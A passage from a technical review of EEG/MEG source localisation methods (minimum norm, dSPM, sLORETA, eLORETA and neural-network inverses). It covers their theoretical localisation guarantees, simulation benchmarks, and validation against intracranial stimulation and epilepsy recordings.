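Putting Kᵢ and Kⱼ in place of x and y and dividing both sides by KᵢᵀMKᵢ gives

squared sLORETA value at i ≤ a² KⱼᵀMKⱼ

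The right-hand side is the squared value at j, the true location, so no other location can have a larger squared value. Another location can have an equal one only if its column is a multiple of Kⱼ. Lahtinen (2024), in *On Bias and Its Reduction via Standardization*, proves a more general version, in which the assumed variance can differ between locations.

sLORETA ranks locations by the angle between their columns and the readings, with M determining how angles are measured. In the worked example, the cosine of the angle between the deep source's column and either surface source's column is 0.686, so when only the deep source is active, the value at each surface source is 68.6 per cent of the peak. If the direction of the current is unknown, each location has three columns, and sLORETA measures how much of the readings those three can explain together. The true location's columns explain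 the readings completely, so no other location can score higher.

The proof works for any positive definite matrix in place of M, including the identity matrix. With the identity, the method multiplies the readings by each column and divides by that column's length. This is template matching, which does not estimate currents, yet it always locates a single noiseless source correctly. Hauk, Wakeman and Henson (2011), in *Comparison of noise-normalized minimum norm estimates for MEG analysis*, warn that even "trivial" methods with otherwise very undesirable properties can have zero localisation error.

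Pascual-Marqui's 2007 paper presents the same family of methods but uses a different argument. It treats Kᵢ as a continuous variable and shows that the derivative of the squared value is zero when Kᵢ equals Kⱼ. A zero derivative can mark a minimum as well as a maximum, and the paper's stated conditions for MEG, that the matrix be symmetric and non-singular, do not exclude a minimum. The matrix with 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere meets both conditions, but for a source with column (1, 0), the squared value is 1 at the true location and 4/3 at a location with column (2, 1). sLORETA's matrix is positive definite, so the paper's conclusion about sLORETA is correct, but proving it requires the inequality.

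### Why dSPM has no such guarantee

With independent noise of variance 1 at each sensor, dSPM divides the same estimate by a different quantity:

squared dSPM value at i = a² (KᵢᵀMKⱼ)² / (KᵢᵀM²Kᵢ)

The dSPM numerator contains M but the denominator contains M², so the inequality no longer guarantees that the maximum is at the true location. The dSPM value is highest where MKᵢ, rather than Kᵢ, is closest to parallel with the readings, which may not be at the true location.

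This happens in a new example with two sensors. Sources A, B and C have the columns (2, 1), (1, 1) and (3, −1), and α is 0. Only source B is active, at strength 1.

| | Source A | Source B (active) | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | 0.476 | 0.405 | −0.119 |
| dSPM | 1.313 | 1.187 | −0.300 |
| sLORETA | 0.605 | 0.636 | −0.120 |

Minimum norm and dSPM both peak at source A, which is the wrong location. sLORETA peaks at the right one, source B, but only by a small margin, since its value at A is 95 per cent of its value at B.

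### The conditions behind the proof

According to Phillips and colleagues, the single-source guarantee requires a correct forward model and a correct noise model. The proof uses the forward model in its first step, which takes the readings to be an exact multiple of a column of the calculated K. Suppose the deep source in the original example produces readings of (0.7, 0.28), but the researcher's head model predicts (0.5, 0.5). The sLORETA value is then 0.332 at source 1 and 0.327 at the deep source, so the peak is in the wrong place even without noise.

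A dipole can fit the data well and still be in the wrong place. Yeo and colleagues simulated MEG readings from a spherical head and fitted a single dipole to them, using different origins for the coordinate system. Changing the origin changed how much each stretch of current contributed in their forward model. For some origins, the dipole fitted the data very well but lay on the path of the return current instead of at the neural source.

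The columns also have to differ in direction. If two locations have parallel columns, their sLORETA values are exactly equal. Lahtinen shows that assuming a larger variance for one of the two breaks the tie in its favour. The chosen location then depends on the researcher's assumption, because both locations fit the readings equally well.

An active patch of cortex covers many points, so its readings are a sum of many columns and need not be a multiple of any one of them. *Spatial fidelity of MEG/EEG source estimates* reports that in simulations with extended patches at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, the peak rarely coincided exactly with the centre of the patch, even for sLORETA and eLORETA.

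### The dispute over noise

In 2005 two groups, Sekihara and colleagues and Greenblatt and colleagues, showed that sensor noise biases sLORETA. The reason is visible in the average of the squared map over many recordings. If each sensor has independent noise of variance σ², the noise adds this amount at location i:

σ² (KᵢᵀM²Kᵢ) / (KᵢᵀMKᵢ)

This quantity differs between locations, so it can raise a wrong location above the right one. In the three-source example, it is 0.237σ² at each surface source and 0.222σ² at the deep one. A deep source of strength 1 adds 0.111 at its own location and 0.052 at each surface source. The average map therefore peaks at the surface only when σ exceeds 2, which is very heavy noise, four times the reading that the source produces at each sensor. dSPM's noise term, by contrast, is the same everywhere because dSPM divides by the standard deviation of the noise,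 but its signal may peak in the wrong place.

Pascual-Marqui replied in the 2007 paper that the critics had left out the brain's own background activity. He assumed that every location has independent background activity of the same variance, in addition to the sensor noise. If α equals the sensor noise variance divided by the background variance, the covariance of the combined noise at the sensors is proportional to M⁻¹. This cancels one factor of M in the numerator and makes the noise term the same at every location. Adding a constant to a map doesn't move its highest point, so the average map peaks at the true source.

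Both sides are correct under their own assumptions. Pascual-Marqui calls the conditions with background activity "arguably much more realistic". A living brain is always active, but not equally and independently everywhere. When most people close their eyes, for example, they develop a strong rhythm over the back of the head, with large areas of cortex oscillating together. With background activity like that, the noise term varies between locations again. The researcher also has to know the ratio of the two variances to set α.

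A method that is unbiased on average can still pick the wrong location in a single recording. Lahtinen proves a lower bound on the probability that the true location has the highest value in one noisy measurement. The bound falls as the noise grows and as the closest competing column becomes more nearly parallel to the true one. For the deep source in the three-source example, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 at each sensor, the bound is 89 per cent, while a direct calculation puts the probability at over 99 per cent. The bound weakens rapidly in larger arrays. With 300 sensors and a competing column at a cosine of 0.99, it reaches 50 per cent only if the signal at a typical sensor is at least about a hundred times the noise. This requirement may not matter much in practice, because when columns are this similar, a miss will often land close to the true source.

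In simulations described in *Advanced EEG Source Models from the Perspective of FEM and Inverse Solutions* (2026), noise with about 3 per cent of the signal's power had no significant effect on sLORETA's depth estimates for most of the mathematical source models tested. For shallow sources in one model, however, the average distance that the estimated activity would have to move to match the true source rose from about 55 mm to about 80 mm.

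### Cross-talk does not depend on the scaling

These guarantees all concern where a single source appears on the map. A researcher who follows activity at a chosen location over time needs to know how much of the estimate there comes from other places. The resolution matrix R = TK, where T turns readings into estimates, describes both. Column j is the point-spread function for location j. Row i is the cross-talk function for location i, which gives the weight of each true source in the estimate there. For the minimum-norm estimate with equal, independent noise at the sensors, R is symmetric, so the two functions for each location are identical.

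dSPM and sLORETA multiply each row of the minimum-norm T by a number, which multiplies the same row of R by the same number. Within a column, each entry gets a different multiplier, so the peak of a point-spread function can move. Within a row, every entry gets the same multiplier, so the proportions stay as they were. For the deep location in the three-source example, the rows are:

| | Weight of source 1 | Weight of source 2 | Weight of deep source |
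|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| dSPM | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| sLORETA | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

In all three, the estimate at the deep location gives each surface source twice the weight of the deep source it is supposed to represent. Hauk and colleagues conclude that the choice between these estimators makes no difference when researchers use them as spatial filters, to extract one region's activity from the mixture. Plotted over time, the estimate at that location would have the same shape with any of them, and its correlation with the estimate from another location would be the same.

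eLORETA puts its weights inside the matrix inversion, so it can change the shape of the cross-talk, but only within limits that apply to every linear estimator. Each row of R is a weighted sum of the rows of K. With two sensors, any linear estimate at the deep location is w₁ times the first reading plus w₂ times the second. It responds to the three sources with weights 2w₁, 2w₂ and (w₁ + w₂)/2. To exclude both surface sources, w₁ and w₂ must both be zero, which excludes the deep source as well. The third sensor described earlier would make the separation possible, but if each sensor has independent noise, the combination that isolates the deep source has about 2.4 times the noise of a single reading.

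The number of sensors also limits how much of a source's activity the minimum-norm estimate can assign to the correct location. With α at 0 and no redundant sensors, KT is the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of TK and KT have the same sum, so the diagonal of R adds up to the number of sensors, which is 2 in the example. With 300 sensors and 10,000 candidate locations, the average diagonal entry is 0.03, which means the estimate recovers on average 3 per cent of a source's strength at its own location. Raising α lowers that figure.

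### Why a perfect single-source record does not help with two

The sLORETA guarantee applies to each column of R separately and does not constrain where the sum of two columns peaks. In the earlier ghost-source example, the guarantee makes the ghost unavoidable, because the two surface sources together produce the same readings as a single deep source. An estimator that always locates a single source correctly must choose the deep location for those readings, whichever sources produced them. This is true of any such estimator, linear or not, that uses only the readings from one moment.

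Avoiding the error requires further information. Lahtinen, for example, uses a Kalman filter, which carries an estimate forward from one moment to the next and so provides an informed guess about the sources before each new set of readings. In Lahtinen's numerical examples, this extended form of standardisation recovers and tracks several correlated sources that are active at the same time, which the original sLORETA cannot do.

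## Tests with simulated sources

The single-source guarantee requires a point source, noiseless readings and a correct head model. Simulations let researchers drop these conditions one at a time. Because researchers choose the true source, they can measure exactly how far each estimate is from it.

### From a known source to a score

The researcher starts with a head model with thousands of candidate locations, makes one or more of them active, and multiplies by the lead field K to get the sensor readings. The researcher then adds random noise, runs the estimator on the readings, and compares the resulting map with the true pattern. A full test repeats this for many source positions and many draws of noise. Researchers usually give the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the signal and the noise have equal power, and each extra 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten, so at 5 dB the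 signal has about three times the power of the noise.

Most studies use three kinds of score. Localisation error is the distance from the true source to the map's peak. Spatial spread is the typical distance of the mapped activity from that peak or from the true source, with stronger values weighted more heavily. False positives are highlighted areas or separate peaks where nothing is active.

A method can do well on one score and badly on another, so the exact definition of each score matters. Halder, Talwar and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Evaluation in Estimating Sources Underlying Brain Oscillations*, measured localisation error from the highlighted cluster nearest to the true source. A taller peak on the other side of the head would not change that error and would appear only in their count of false positives.

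### The same head model twice

Many simulations use the same K to generate the readings and invert them. Mathematicians call this an "inverse crime", and Morik, Hashemi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Brain Source Reconstruction by Initializing 3D Neural Networks*, warn that it can make results over-optimistic. In a real patient, the calculated K always differs from the true one, and such a test leaves out that error.

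Such tests also usually place the simulated source exactly on one of the candidate locations, so the error can be zero. On a cubic grid with 1 cm spacing, a real source could lie almost 9 mm from the nearest candidate, and even an estimator that picked that candidate would miss the source by that much.

The remedy is to simulate with one head model and invert with another. Morik and his co-authors generated their test readings with a skull conductivity of 0.0113 siemens per metre, but calculated the estimators' K with 0.006. They also took the test anatomy from a different head than the one used to train their own method.

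### One source at a time

In 2011 Hauk and colleagues compared minimum norm, dSPM and sLORETA using head shapes, sensor positions and noise measurements from 17 people in a real experiment with a 306-channel MEG machine. For each person, they simulated a single point source at each of about 10,000 locations on the cortex in turn and computed the resulting map. They used the same K to simulate the readings and to estimate the sources, and added no noise to the readings, so sLORETA's localisation error was zero everywhere, as the proof requires.

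Minimum norm misplaced sources by more than 5 cm in places far from the sensors, such as the Sylvian fissure, the deep groove above the temporal lobe. dSPM was several centimetres more accurate there, but minimum norm was 1 to 2 cm more accurate near the crowns of the cortical folds. Minimum norm also gave more compact maps than dSPM or sLORETA over most of the cortex.

A source in the insula, a patch of cortex inside the Sylvian fissure, shows the trade-off. The minimum-norm map peaked about 3 cm away, closer to the sensors. The dSPM and sLORETA maps peaked around the true location but had other peaks of almost the same height in the frontal and temporal lobes. Someone looking at such a map from a real patient could not tell which peaks were false without knowing how many sources were active. The insula source also appeared only about a twentieth as strong as an equal source at the back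 of the head, so a second active source there could easily hide it. Hauk and his co-authors concluded that for complex patterns of activity it is "not obvious" that dSPM or sLORETA improves on minimum norm.

A later study, by Hauk, Stenroos and Treder (2022), in *Towards an objective evaluation of EEG/MEG source estimation methods*, added 70 EEG electrodes to the 306 MEG channels and tested more estimators on data from 16 people. It included two beamformers, one using the covariance of recordings made before a picture appeared and the other using the covariance from 50 to 250 milliseconds afterwards. These are the averages over the cortex, in centimetres:

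| | Localisation error | Spatial spread | Distance to peak of cross-talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Minimum norm, depth-weighted | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| dSPM | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| sLORETA | 0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| eLORETA | 0 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Beamformer, before picture | 0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Beamformer, after picture | 0.6 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The last column gives the distance between a location and the place whose activity most affects the estimate there. The five minimum-norm methods do equally poorly on this measure, and the beamformers do worse. The differences in spread among the five are also small compared with the spread itself. With any of them, a single point of activity appears as a blur that extends roughly 3 cm from its peak.

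The average errors do not show the effect of depth. The correlation between a source's depth and its localisation error was 0.92 for minimum norm but −0.09 for dSPM, so dSPM's error was about the same at all depths. According to the paper, eLORETA might count as the best method in this comparison, but the choice depends on what a researcher wants to measure. The paper also presents the results as an upper limit on real performance, because noise affected the calculation only through the design of the estimators, and because combined EEG and MEG is the most favourable arrangement now available.

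### Noise and depth

Grech and colleagues did add noise to the readings. They modelled the head as three nested spheres, with 32 electrodes and 755 candidate locations 1 cm apart, and placed a single source at each of 108 positions in turn. Each position had 100 trials at each of four noise levels. The table gives average localisation errors in centimetres at the heaviest noise level, 5 dB:

| | Surface sources | Mid-depth sources | Deep sources |
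|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted minimum norm | 3.46 | 5.08 | 5.91 |
| LORETA | 2.32 | 1.51 | 2.30 |
| sLORETA | 0.99 | 1.61 | 1.79 |
| sLORETA without regularisation | 4.47 | 6.46 | 6.48 |

The simulated brain had a radius of 7 cm, so an error of 6.5 cm makes the map useless. Regularisation cut sLORETA's error to about a quarter of that. At 25 dB, regularised sLORETA made no errors at any depth, while weighted minimum norm mislocated deep sources by 3.89 cm. A fourth method, which repeatedly discards weak locations to sharpen the map, needed far more computation but was less accurate than regularised sLORETA at every depth and noise level.

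Grech and his co-authors also computed a score that penalises ghosts. It multiplies each peak's distance from the true source by the peak's height relative to the tallest, then adds up the results. For deep sources at 5 dB, regularised sLORETA scored 1.80 and weighted minimum norm scored 34.72. The main peak accounted for 1.79 of sLORETA's score, so there were almost no ghosts.

The near-absence of ghosts in the spherical model seems to contradict the ghosts that Hauk's group found with sLORETA for a source in the insula. The difference probably comes from the shape of the source space. Grech's group used a regular grid filling a solid ball, where sLORETA values change gradually from one location to the next. On a folded cortex with fixed current directions, two patches can be far apart along the surface and still produce similar readings. The folded cortex is closer to a real brain, so the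 spherical result is weak evidence about patients.

Grech and his co-authors did not invent any of the four methods they compared, but many other comparisons are by a method's inventor. In Pascual-Marqui's first tests of sLORETA, as Grech and his co-authors summarise them, it had lower errors and less blurring than dSPM. The developers of a rival method, SSLOFO, found that both SSLOFO and sLORETA had zero localisation error with a single source, but that energy error was 2.99 per cent for SSLOFO and 99.55 per cent for sLORETA. Energy error measures how well the height of the peak matches the strength of the source. sLORETA values do not estimate that strength, so its high energy error is weak evidence of how accurately it locates activity.

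### Patches and pairs of sources

Halder and his co-authors tested eLORETA, minimum norm and two beamformers on simulated activity in the hearing areas on both sides of the brain. They simulated single points and clusters of about 100 points within a radius of 12 mm, then added the signals to real resting EEG for realistic noise. For brief pulses, eLORETA's localisation error was about 1 cm or less, and it produced fewer false positives than minimum norm or the beamformer tested on the same pulses. The other beamformer, designed for rhythmic activity, did well on two sources when they oscillated exactly out of step, but poorly at the other three phase differences tested.

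The result for eLORETA is encouraging, but the two hearing areas lie about 12 cm apart, roughly four times the blur in the 2022 comparison, so their maps overlap little. The test does not show how well eLORETA would work with two neighbouring sources, or with two surface sources that together resemble a deep one.

When the active area is a patch, the best estimator is the one whose assumptions best match that shape. In *Advanced EEG Source Models from the Perspective of FEM and Inverse Solutions*, sLORETA was more accurate for patch-like sources than SHAL1R, a related method that assumes only a few active points. The Kalman filter version of standardisation, which suits widespread activity, underestimated isolated deep sources because it treated their weak signals as noise.

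Even the way a simulation represents a source can change the ranking. A point-like current is hard to represent in a head model made of small blocks, so researchers use one of several approximations. In *Forward--Inverse Interplay in FEM-Based EEG Source Imaging* (2026), two of these approximations made sLORETA appear to reconstruct sources far from the sensors better than those close to them. The paper interprets this as a sign that the simulated deep activity may be unrealistic. It also found that source locations remained highly ambiguous at every depth for both sLORETA and SHAL1R.

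### Networks that learn to invert

Simulation can also produce training data. A researcher generates thousands of source patterns with their corresponding readings, and trains a neural network to predict the pattern from the readings. In every study described below, the developers tested their own network.

The 2024 paper by Morik and colleagues introduced 3D-PIUNet, which computes an eLORETA map from 61 electrodes and then refines it with a network that processes three-dimensional images. The training examples contained one to 20 sources, each a smooth blob 10 to 80 mm wide. The main score was the distance the estimated activity would have to move to match the true pattern, divided by the same distance for a uniform map. For single sources at 20 dB, eLORETA scored 0.58 and 3D-PIUNet about 0.20. A plain network with 774 million parameters, about 70 times as many as the standard 3D-PIUNet,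 scored 0.38.

This large gain comes from a test with mismatched skull conductivities. But the score penalises blur as well as misplacement, so eLORETA would score badly even with its peak in the right place. The advantage also shrank as sources were added. 3D-PIUNet's accuracy dropped with more than three active regions, and it outperformed the other methods only with five or fewer. With several sources, it tended to reconstruct the strongest and miss the weak ones. The paper used sLORETA and dSPM only as alternative starting maps, so it doesn't report how much 3D-PIUNet improves on either.

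Buda, Gambosi and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning Approach to EEG Subcortical Source Localization*, do compare their network with both. They designed it for structures beneath the cortex and tested it against nine classical solvers, including depth-weighted versions of minimum norm, dSPM and sLORETA. These are the median localisation errors, in millimetres, for four simulated regions:

| | Large area of cortex | Putamen (deep) | Medium area of cortex | Hippocampus (deep) |
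|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Minimum norm | 15 | 48 | 14 | 38 |
| dSPM | 25 | 21 | 25 | 21 |
| sLORETA | 5 | 16 | 22 | 12 |
| eLORETA | 16 | 27 | 24 | 17 |
| Random guess | 80 | 67 | 82 | 48 |

The network was more accurate than dSPM in all four regions, by 11 to 18 mm. It beat sLORETA by 13 mm in the putamen, 12 mm in the medium area of cortex and only 2 mm in the hippocampus, but sLORETA was more accurate for the large area of cortex. The results for the classical methods also fit those of Hauk's group, since minimum norm did much worse on deep sources while dSPM's error hardly changed with depth.

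Four regions in one person's head are a small sample, and the comparison probably favours the network. To avoid an inverse crime, Buda and his co-authors simulated the scalp signals with one head model and ran the classical solvers with another. But they trained the network on signals from the first model, and the test signals appear to come from the same simulator. If so, only the classical solvers used a head model that didn't match the test signals.

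*FAIR-ESI* (2026) reports a much larger gap. In one set of simulated 306-channel MEG recordings, sLORETA's average localisation error was about 80 mm, compared with about 2 mm for the new network. Random guessing produced roughly an 80 mm error for the areas of cortex in Buda's test, where sLORETA missed by 5 and 22 mm. Because these results differ so much, the gap must depend heavily on the simulated signals, the noise and the settings of the older method. Leaving out regularisation alone can multiply sLORETA's error by about four, as the spherical-head results showed.

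### What the training data supply

A network given only the readings from one moment has no more information about the brain than sLORETA. Starting from an eLORETA map does not change this. The map in 3D-PIUNet contains 14,457 numbers, three for each of 4,819 locations, but all of them are calculated from 61 readings. Anything the network adds comes from its training examples.

In the earlier ghost-source example, a pair of surface sources, each of strength 1, gives the same readings, (2, 2), as one deep source of strength 4, so the network must return the same map for either. Suppose a share p of the training examples with those readings came from the deep source and the rest from the surface pair. If training minimises the squared error, the best output is the average of the two patterns, weighted by how often each occurred, which is 1 − p at each surface source and 4p at the deep one.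 The map peaks at the deep source if p is more than one fifth, and at the surface sources if p is less.

3D-PIUNet's training minimises the absolute error instead. In the example, the best output is then only the pattern that was more common in training. The map is sharp and fits the readings exactly, even when it is wrong. The training examples act as a prior, an assumption about which patterns are likely, just as the preference for small currents does in the minimum-norm estimate. A learned prior can be much more realistic than that preference, but Morik and his co-authors acknowledge that the smooth blobs they trained on may not capture the variety of real brain activity, which could limit the method's performance on clinical data.

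Suzuki, Wada and Sugiura (2026), in *CANDLE*, build the distinction between data and prior into their network. After one part of the network has removed noise from the readings, they calculate the portion of the source pattern that the sensors can detect. For the readings (2, 2), this is the minimum-norm estimate with α at 0, which is (0.889, 0.889, 0.444). Another part of the network then adds the null-space portion, which in this example would be some multiple of the invisible pattern (1, 1, −4). Adding 0.111 times that pattern leaves only the two surface sources active, and subtracting 0.889 times it leaves only the deep one. Both results produce the same readings, so the network has to choose between them using what it learned in training.

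CANDLE's developers condensed more than 26,000 functional MRI maps into the 800 source patterns used to train it, and simulated these patterns in the heads of 1,113 people. On simulated EEG, it outperformed sLORETA, eLORETA and five other methods. Its overlap score, where 1 means that the estimated and true regions coincide, was 0.48, compared with 0.33 for the next best method. By one measure, the distance between the two regions' boundaries was 37.3 mm, compared with 39.8 mm for the runner-up. The test heads belonged to people who were not in the training set, but the sources came from the same 800 patterns. An epileptic discharge starts in diseased tissue and may not resemble any of these patterns.

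A network can gain real information if it receives more data. *Decoupling Time and Space* (Morik, Palarus and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to 3D-PIUNet, which uses a whole stretch of EEG instead of a single moment. Like a beamformer, it can therefore use timing to separate some patterns that look identical at any one instant. The developers also trained it on many head models, and in the later stages about 60 per cent of the examples used one K to produce the readings and a different one to invert them. This brought its results with a standard head model closer to those with a model of the person's own head. The training data still impose the assumption that sources stay in one place throughout a recording, but the sources of epileptic spikes often move.

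## Tests against electrodes inside the brain

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a third of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures start, and they often implant electrodes first to find it. In stereo-EEG (SEEG), each electrode is a shaft about a millimetre wide, with a row of metal contacts that record inside the brain for days or weeks. These patients give researchers a known source in a real head, which a simulation cannot provide. Researchers can pass a small current between two neighbouring contacts and try to locate it from the scalp readings. They can also record a natural discharge from inside and outside the head at the same time, then compare the locations that the two recordings give.

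### Locating an injected pulse

Mikulan, Russo and colleagues (2020) released the first public collection of injected-current recordings, Localize-MI, and described it in *Simultaneous human intracerebral stimulation and HD-EEG, ground-truth for source localization methods*. It contains 61 sessions from seven patients, recorded with 256 scalp electrodes. In each session, the researchers sent 40 or 60 identical pulses through one pair of contacts in healthy tissue and averaged the scalp readings. Each pulse lasted half a millisecond and carried between 0.1 and 5 milliamperes. They located the pulse rather than the brain's response to it, because the response might arise some distance from the contacts.

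The study tested minimum norm, dSPM and eLORETA, but not sLORETA. Each session produced 4,800 maps, one for every combination of the three methods, four levels of regularisation, ten depth weightings, ten limits on the direction of the currents and four electrode counts. The best map in each session missed the true site by 5.39 mm on average, but identifying that map required already knowing the true site. Across all the settings, the error generally ranged from about 2 to 50 mm.

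For each extra millimetre between the contacts and the skin, the error grew by 0.70 mm for minimum norm and 0.16 mm for eLORETA, but shrank by 0.27 mm for dSPM. dSPM was therefore more accurate for deep sources than for shallow ones.

*An in–vivo validation of ESI methods with focal sources* (Pascarella, Mikulan and colleagues, 2023) tested ten methods, including sLORETA, on the same 61 sessions. Even with the best setting for each session, the average error ranged from 1.2 cm to 2.5 cm across methods. The two most accurate methods both assume that only a few points are active, which suits a pulse between two contacts. sLORETA was sometimes better than minimum norm but never better than dSPM. Its error grew with depth, while dSPM's did not change significantly.

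In theory, sLORETA should have done much better. An injected pulse is close to the case that the single-source proof covers, because it is one tiny source with very little noise. The candidate locations were 4.9 mm apart on average, so with a correct lead field the peak should usually have fallen within a few millimetres of the contacts. Pascarella and colleagues found no relation between a session's signal-to-noise ratio and its error, so most of sLORETA's error probably came from the head model.

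All the minimum-norm methods did best at a regularisation setting meant for recordings with as much noise as signal, although these recordings were far cleaner. Pascarella and colleagues call this puzzling and suggest that errors in the head model may act like extra noise.

Adding scalp electrodes did little to help. For a single strong source, 32 were enough. With 128 or 256, sLORETA's maps were less blurred than with 64, but its locations were slightly less accurate. Agreement between methods was also unreliable as a sign of accuracy, because in some sessions they gave similar locations that were all far from the true one. The methods used the same head model, so an error in it could have shifted all their estimates in the same direction.

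### What a wrong skull value costs

Unnwongse, Rampp and colleagues (2023), in *Validating EEG source imaging using intracranial electrical stimulation*, repeated every localisation with 11 values for the skull's conductivity to measure how that part of the head model affected the results. They used dipole fitting, not sLORETA or dSPM, with 37 scalp electrodes and a head model built from each patient's own scan.

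The researchers enrolled 11 patients and stimulated 553 pairs of contacts. Excluding runs with artefacts, overloaded amplifiers or missing pulses left 341 averaged pulses from nine patients. Fitting each of these with 11 conductivities produced 3,751 dipoles, and they kept the 3,619 that explained at least 80 per cent of the signal. The 3,619 localisations reported in the paper's abstract are therefore 341 tests, each repeated up to 11 times.

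The table gives the average error in millimetres for five of the 11 values. Each column heading is the model's ratio of scalp to skull conductivity.

| Depth below the inner skull | 8 | 16 | 24 | 80 | 330 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 mm | 16.6 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| 10–20 mm | 16.8 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| 20–30 mm | 13.3 | 12.5 | 12.8 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| 30–40 mm | 10.3 | 11.0 | 12.3 | 20.4 | 23.1 |
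| Over 40 mm | 10.7 | 12.8 | 15.0 | 23.4 | 26.0 |

The choice of ratio made no significant difference for shallow sources. For the deepest sources, changing the ratio from the traditional 80 to 16 cut the error from 23.4 to 12.8 mm. The effect was similar in the inner part of the temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is a common origin of seizures. The average error there was 22.5 mm with a ratio of 80 and 11.2 mm with a ratio of 8.

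The pattern of voltages on the scalp is more blurred when the skull is more resistive or the source is deeper. A model with too resistive a skull overestimates the blur caused by bone, so the fitted dipole ends up too close to the surface. If the modelled skull is too conductive, the dipole ends up too deep.

The ratio with the smallest error may not be the true one. A ratio of 8 moves dipoles inward, which helps with deep sources whether or not the patient's skull conducts that well. It gave the worst results for the shallowest sources. Unnwongse and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies whose weighted average corresponds to a ratio of about 21 in their model. However, skull conductivity varies from person to person, and clinics have no practical way to measure it in each patient.

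The ratio assumed for the skull can even determine whether deep sources seem harder to locate. Error rose with depth at a ratio of 80 (a correlation of 0.38), was unrelated to depth at 24, and fell with depth at 8 (−0.42). Both analyses of Localize-MI used a ratio of 50, so part of sLORETA's loss of accuracy with depth may have come from the assumed ratio rather than the estimator.

A dipole's fit to the readings does not reveal the mistake, at least at the 80 per cent threshold. Of the 341 pulses, 335 met this threshold with a ratio of 8 and 326 with a ratio of 330, although the higher ratio placed the deepest sources on average 15 mm further from their true positions.

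Unnwongse and colleagues estimate that each hole drilled in the skull to implant the electrodes added about 0.9 mm to the localisation error, although holes of this size had almost no effect in earlier simulations. Patients who have a scalp EEG before implantation have no such holes, so in this respect the tests may slightly overstate the error.

### Why a pulse is easier to find than a discharge

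In most other respects, an injected pulse is unusually easy to localise. The contacts in Localize-MI were 2 mm long with gaps of 1.5 mm, so their centres were 3.5 mm apart. A current dipole's strength is the current multiplied by the distance it travels, so even the weakest pulses, at 0.1 milliamperes, reached about 350 nanoampere-metres. That is 35 times the 10 nanoampere-metres behind a typical scalp response, and the strongest pulses were 50 times as strong as the weakest.

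A pulse also starts at a known moment and repeats exactly, so averaging removes most of the noise without blurring the signal. Epileptic discharges vary from one to the next, so averaging can blur them. According to Unnwongse and colleagues, a discharge between seizures must involve at least 6 to 10 square centimetres of cortex before it is visible on the scalp, and by then it may have spread from where it began. A single peak on a map is a poor description of an active area that large.

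Unnwongse and colleagues therefore describe their results as a possible best case. Pascarella and colleagues say that their results do not extend to several simultaneous sources or to sources that cover a large area. *Virtual iEEG from Scalp EEG* (2026), a review of attempts to infer internal recordings from scalp recordings, uses both sets of stimulation data to illustrate the gap between accuracy under favourable conditions and accuracy when nobody knows the answer in advance.

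In one respect, a pulse is harder to locate than natural brain activity, which changes much more slowly. A pulse is so short that it contains very high frequencies, and Pascarella and colleagues question whether the usual head models, which treat the electric field at each instant as if it were constant, still hold for it.

### Natural discharges recorded inside and outside

The true location is less certain for natural discharges, because the internal electrodes sample only the places that doctors chose for clinical reasons, and the strongest activity may lie between them. Unnwongse and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of scalp EEG with simultaneous internal recordings. In one, fitted dipoles were on average 47 mm from the seizure onset recorded by the internal electrodes. In the other, which used both dipoles and maps, the median distance was 30 to 33 mm.

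*Assessing Strengths and Limitations of Magnetoencephalography Source Imaging With Intracerebral EEG*, by Afnan, Fratello and colleagues (2026), reports better results for MEG. The researchers recorded nine patients with epilepsy using 248-sensor MEG and implanted electrodes at the same time. An epileptologist marked discharges using only the MEG, and the researchers then extracted the same moments from the internal recording, whether or not a discharge was visible there. Marking discharges from the MEG alone matches ordinary clinical use, in which a doctor has only the external recording.

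Afnan and colleagues estimated the activity with Maximum Entropy on the Mean, which divides the cortex into patches based on the data and estimates how far the activity extends. They calculated the voltage that each estimated map would produce at every electrode contact inside the brain, then measured the distance between the contact with the highest predicted voltage and the one with the highest measured voltage. The median distance was 15.6 mm, and in eight of the nine patients it was under 30 mm. For two patients with sources near the surface, it was 7.5 and 3.5 mm.

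This score compares one contact with another, so if the map's true peak lay in a region without electrodes, the score would not show how far away it was. Errors can also come from the internal recording. Some of the largest occurred with discharges that were clear in the MEG but barely visible at the internal contacts.

Afnan and colleagues cite a study by Tamilia and colleagues that did use dSPM, on MEG from 24 children with epilepsy. The average error was 20.7 mm for dSPM and 15.4 mm for dipole fits. The internal recordings and the MEG were made at different times, and the reference location was estimated from the internal electrodes. Part of the error may therefore come from the reference or from changes in the discharges between recordings.

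sLORETA has a similar record with seizures. In *Seizure Sources Can Be Imaged from Scalp EEG*, Sun, Sohrabpour and colleagues (2024) compared it with their own neural network on 76-channel EEG recorded during seizures. In the 16 patients whose internal electrodes had shown where the seizures began, the average error was 21.3 mm for sLORETA and 16.9 mm for the network. sLORETA's maps also covered most of the tissue that surgeons later removed, but extended well beyond it.

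Whether an error of about 2 cm matters depends on what doctors plan to do next. Unnwongse and colleagues note that an error of 2 to 3 cm might not change a decision to remove a whole lobe. It would matter for a small operation, for choosing where to implant electrodes, or for destroying tissue with a heated probe or laser.

### Rhythms and connections at rest

Afnan and colleagues also tested activity much weaker than a discharge. They took a minute of each patient's resting MEG and compared the strength of the main brain rhythm at each internal contact with the strength the MEG map predicted there. The median correlation was 0.35. It tended to be higher for the faster alpha and beta rhythms than for the slower theta rhythm, but there were only three patients for each rhythm. The MEG maps were smoother than the internal recordings, which showed sharp contrasts between active and quiet places.

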